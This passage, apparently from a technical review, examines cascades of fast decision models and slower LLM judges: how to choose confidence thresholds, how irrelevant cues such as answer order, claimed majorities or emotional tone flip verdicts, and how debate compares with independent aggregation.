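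Subramanian's results show the same dependence in practice. He measured how well a model's confidence separates its mistakes from its correct verdicts, using the probability that a random mistake has lower confidence than a random correct verdict. A value of 0.5 means confidence is uninformative. Across five question sets, this probability ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 for pplx-decider and from 0.63 to 0.81 for Kev-4B. On LLMBar, which tests judgments about following instructions, a cascade from pplx-decider to Claude Opus 5.5 matched Opus's accuracy of 91.7% while escalating 17% of cases. With Kev-4B as the first stage, the cascade had to escalate 80% of cases to come within a percentage point of that accuracy.

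### Choosing the threshold

A threshold that works on one set of questions may fail on another. On RewardBench 2, the threshold Subramanian had chosen for Jev using a small sample escalated no cases. Li and colleagues had a similar failure when they replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule then set the threshold at 0.7, and on difficult questions the cascade was 4.8 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

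Li and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on about 100 labeled cases from the task. They accept a threshold only if a pessimistic estimate of the lost accuracy, the lower end of a confidence interval, stays within two points. In simulations, using this estimate instead of the average cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%. Choosing a separate threshold for each kind of question reduced that risk to less than 1%.

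### When confidence gives no warning

The October 2026 judge comparison by Lukassen and colleagues found that, for most of the irrelevant cues it tested, decision models were unsure of the verdicts that the cues could overturn. Cues flipped 30% of verdicts given a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. About three in five of the flipped verdicts had a probability below 0.7, although only a quarter of all verdicts did. Escalating verdicts below 0.7 to a second judge would therefore cover most of those that the cues can flip.

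Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they swapped the order of two answers. Jev changed 46% of the verdicts it had given with confidence below 0.6, but only 3 of the 1,293 it had given with confidence of at least 0.9.

Giving the better answer an emotional tone also flipped about half of the verdicts with confidence above 0.9, and adding an invented citation to it flipped 14%. A cascade with a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted all of these verdicts before the cue was added.

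Lukassen and colleagues measured confidence on the prompt without the cue, but a cascade in use receives only the prompt with the cue. When a claimed majority overturns an unsure verdict, the model might remain unsure, and the cascade would escalate, or it might become confident in the wrong answer. We can therefore tell from the flip rates which verdicts are fragile, but not how many of them the cascade would catch.

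Li and colleagues measured confidence on the misleading text itself. When the worse answer was more elaborately written, Jev was wrong in 7.9% of the verdicts it gave with at least 0.9 confidence, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. When Jev judged general responses without any reference, its confidence averaged 0.91 but separated right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance. GPT-5.4 was also close to chance on these responses and even more confident, so neither a stricter threshold nor using GPT-5.4 as a second judge would have helped.

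### Errors that both agents make

Escalating a case helps only if the slow agent gets it right. Lukassen and colleagues estimated how strongly each prompt tends to make judges change their verdicts. The estimates for decision models and for 2026 LLM judges correlated at 0.95, so prompts that changed the verdicts of one kind of judge also tended to change those of the other.

This doesn't mean that an LLM judge repeats 95% of a decision model's errors. When one of a pair of judges changed its verdict under a cue, the other changed its own in 27% of cases, compared with 10% when the first kept its verdict. On average, a second judge would keep its verdict under most of the cues that had changed the first judge's. Emotional tone is the main exception, with an overlap of 75%. Adding an emotional tone to the better answer lowered the median accuracy of LLM judges from 97% to 30%, compared with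 42% for decision models under the same cue. Escalating those cases to an LLM judge would probably make the results worse.

For a claimed majority, escalation is more promising, because none of the 2026 LLM judges showed that bias.

The overlap in errors is also large when judges grade answers against a rubric (a list of criteria). According to Lukassen and colleagues, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that, on the errors Jev was most confident about, about 96% of LLM verdicts gave the same wrong answer. Li and colleagues report that a cascade in that study saved money but was barely more accurate than the best single judge. The LLM judges were low-priced models with no consistent advantage over Jev. When they graded a whole rubric at once, eight comparisons with Jev showed a significant difference before correction for multiple tests, four favoring Jev and four favoring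 the LLMs.

A stronger judge that reasons can correct far more errors. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors. Both judges got the other 15 wrong, about three times as many as expected if their errors had been independent. JudgeBench questions require working out an answer, which GPT-6 Astra could do and Jev could not. An operator therefore gains most from a second judge that can do something the first can't, such as reason through a proof or look up a document.

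### Asking in both orders

Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes position bias, because each answer appears once in each position. This doubles the cost of the fast stage but raises the total cost of the cascade in the example only from 8.4 to 9.4.

Averaging has a small effect on accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight decision models and found changes ranging from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 3.8, and only the largest gain was clearly more than chance. Li and colleagues measured a gain of 0.8 points for Jev. Averaging helps more with judges that change their verdicts while confident. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it raised the probability that a mistake had lower confidence than a correct verdict from 0.82 to 0.91.

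Averaging over both answer orders does not correct for cues that stay attached to an answer. For example, a sentence claiming that 90% of people prefer one answer favors that answer in both orders.

### Hiding popularity counts until after a first judgment

Removing a count from an agent's input prevents the agent from following it. Lukassen and colleagues advise removing claimed majorities, popularity counts and model names that the task does not need, but they did not measure how much this improves verdicts.

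A milder version hides the counts only until the agent has recorded a first judgment, though they may still influence the final one. In the experiments by Qu and colleagues, models also answered before seeing their peers' answers, and still abandoned 63% of their right answers when all six peers were wrong. Recording a first answer therefore gives little protection if the agent can simply replace it. The software would have to keep both answers and treat a change as a reason to escalate to the slow agent, which could look for evidence beyond the count. Lukassen and colleagues did not test this sequence, and its value would depend on how often the counts are informative.

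### Collecting independent answers before sharing them

Agents that see one another's answers too early may copy them. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of combining LLM judges. In a debate, a judge gives a verdict, a critic challenges it, and the judge decides again, for up to three rounds. In the other method, several models judge a pair of responses separately, then a meta-judge model reads their judgments and gives its own verdict.

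The researchers then altered the prompts and counted how many verdicts stayed the same. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on one of their two question sets. The critic in the debate was another copy of the same model.

| Arrangement | Unchanged when the answers swap places | Unchanged when the prompt claims a majority |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 79% | 74% |
| After one round of debate | 66% | 66% |
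| After three rounds of debate | 69% | 70% |
| Meta-judge reading four separate judgments | 85% | 75% |

Debate made verdicts less stable for every pair of models, and further rounds did not restore stability. Becker and colleagues similarly found that debate was never significantly better than a silent vote when one of three agents had read false information.

The meta-judge result above is one of the better ones. Meta-judges were generally less consistent than a single judge when they had only two judgments to read, and slightly less consistent across all the combinations. Larger groups mainly reduced the effect of answer order. They did little to reduce the effect of claimed majorities, because every judge had read the same claim and answering separately protects agents only from one another's influence.

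Ma and colleagues interpret the drop after debate as amplified bias. They did not subtract repetition noise, so part of the drop may be extra randomness from the longer exchange. Their measure also doesn't show whether the verdicts were right.

The choice of critic also matters. When the critic was a model altered so that answer order could not affect it, GPT-4o-mini kept 82% of its verdicts after three rounds, slightly more than it did alone. Adding the same model to the meta-judge's group made little difference.

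### Checking that cited passages support their claims

This safeguard addresses claims that go beyond their source, and either a fast or a slow model can apply it to each citation.

Li and colleagues tested a similar judgment on 3,000 short answers, each with the evidence needed to check it. Jev was right 87.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 88.4%. Jev caught 80% of the unsupported answers and wrongly rejected about 6% of the supported ones. If those rates held for a report with 100 cited claims, of which 20 were unsupported, Jev would flag 16 of the unsupported claims and 4 or 5 of the supported ones. About 5% of the remaining claims would be unsupported, down from 20% in the full report.

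Real reports are probably harder to check than these answers, because only 129 of the 3,000 were longer than 20 words. On 400 summaries of documents, Jev's verdicts matched the human labels 69.8% of the time and GPT-5.4's 69.3%, so paying for the slower model brought no improvement. Splitting a report into single claims before checking them might make the task more like checking short answers, but Li and colleagues did not test that. The check also can't reveal studies that the agent never opened, so a one-sided report would still pass.
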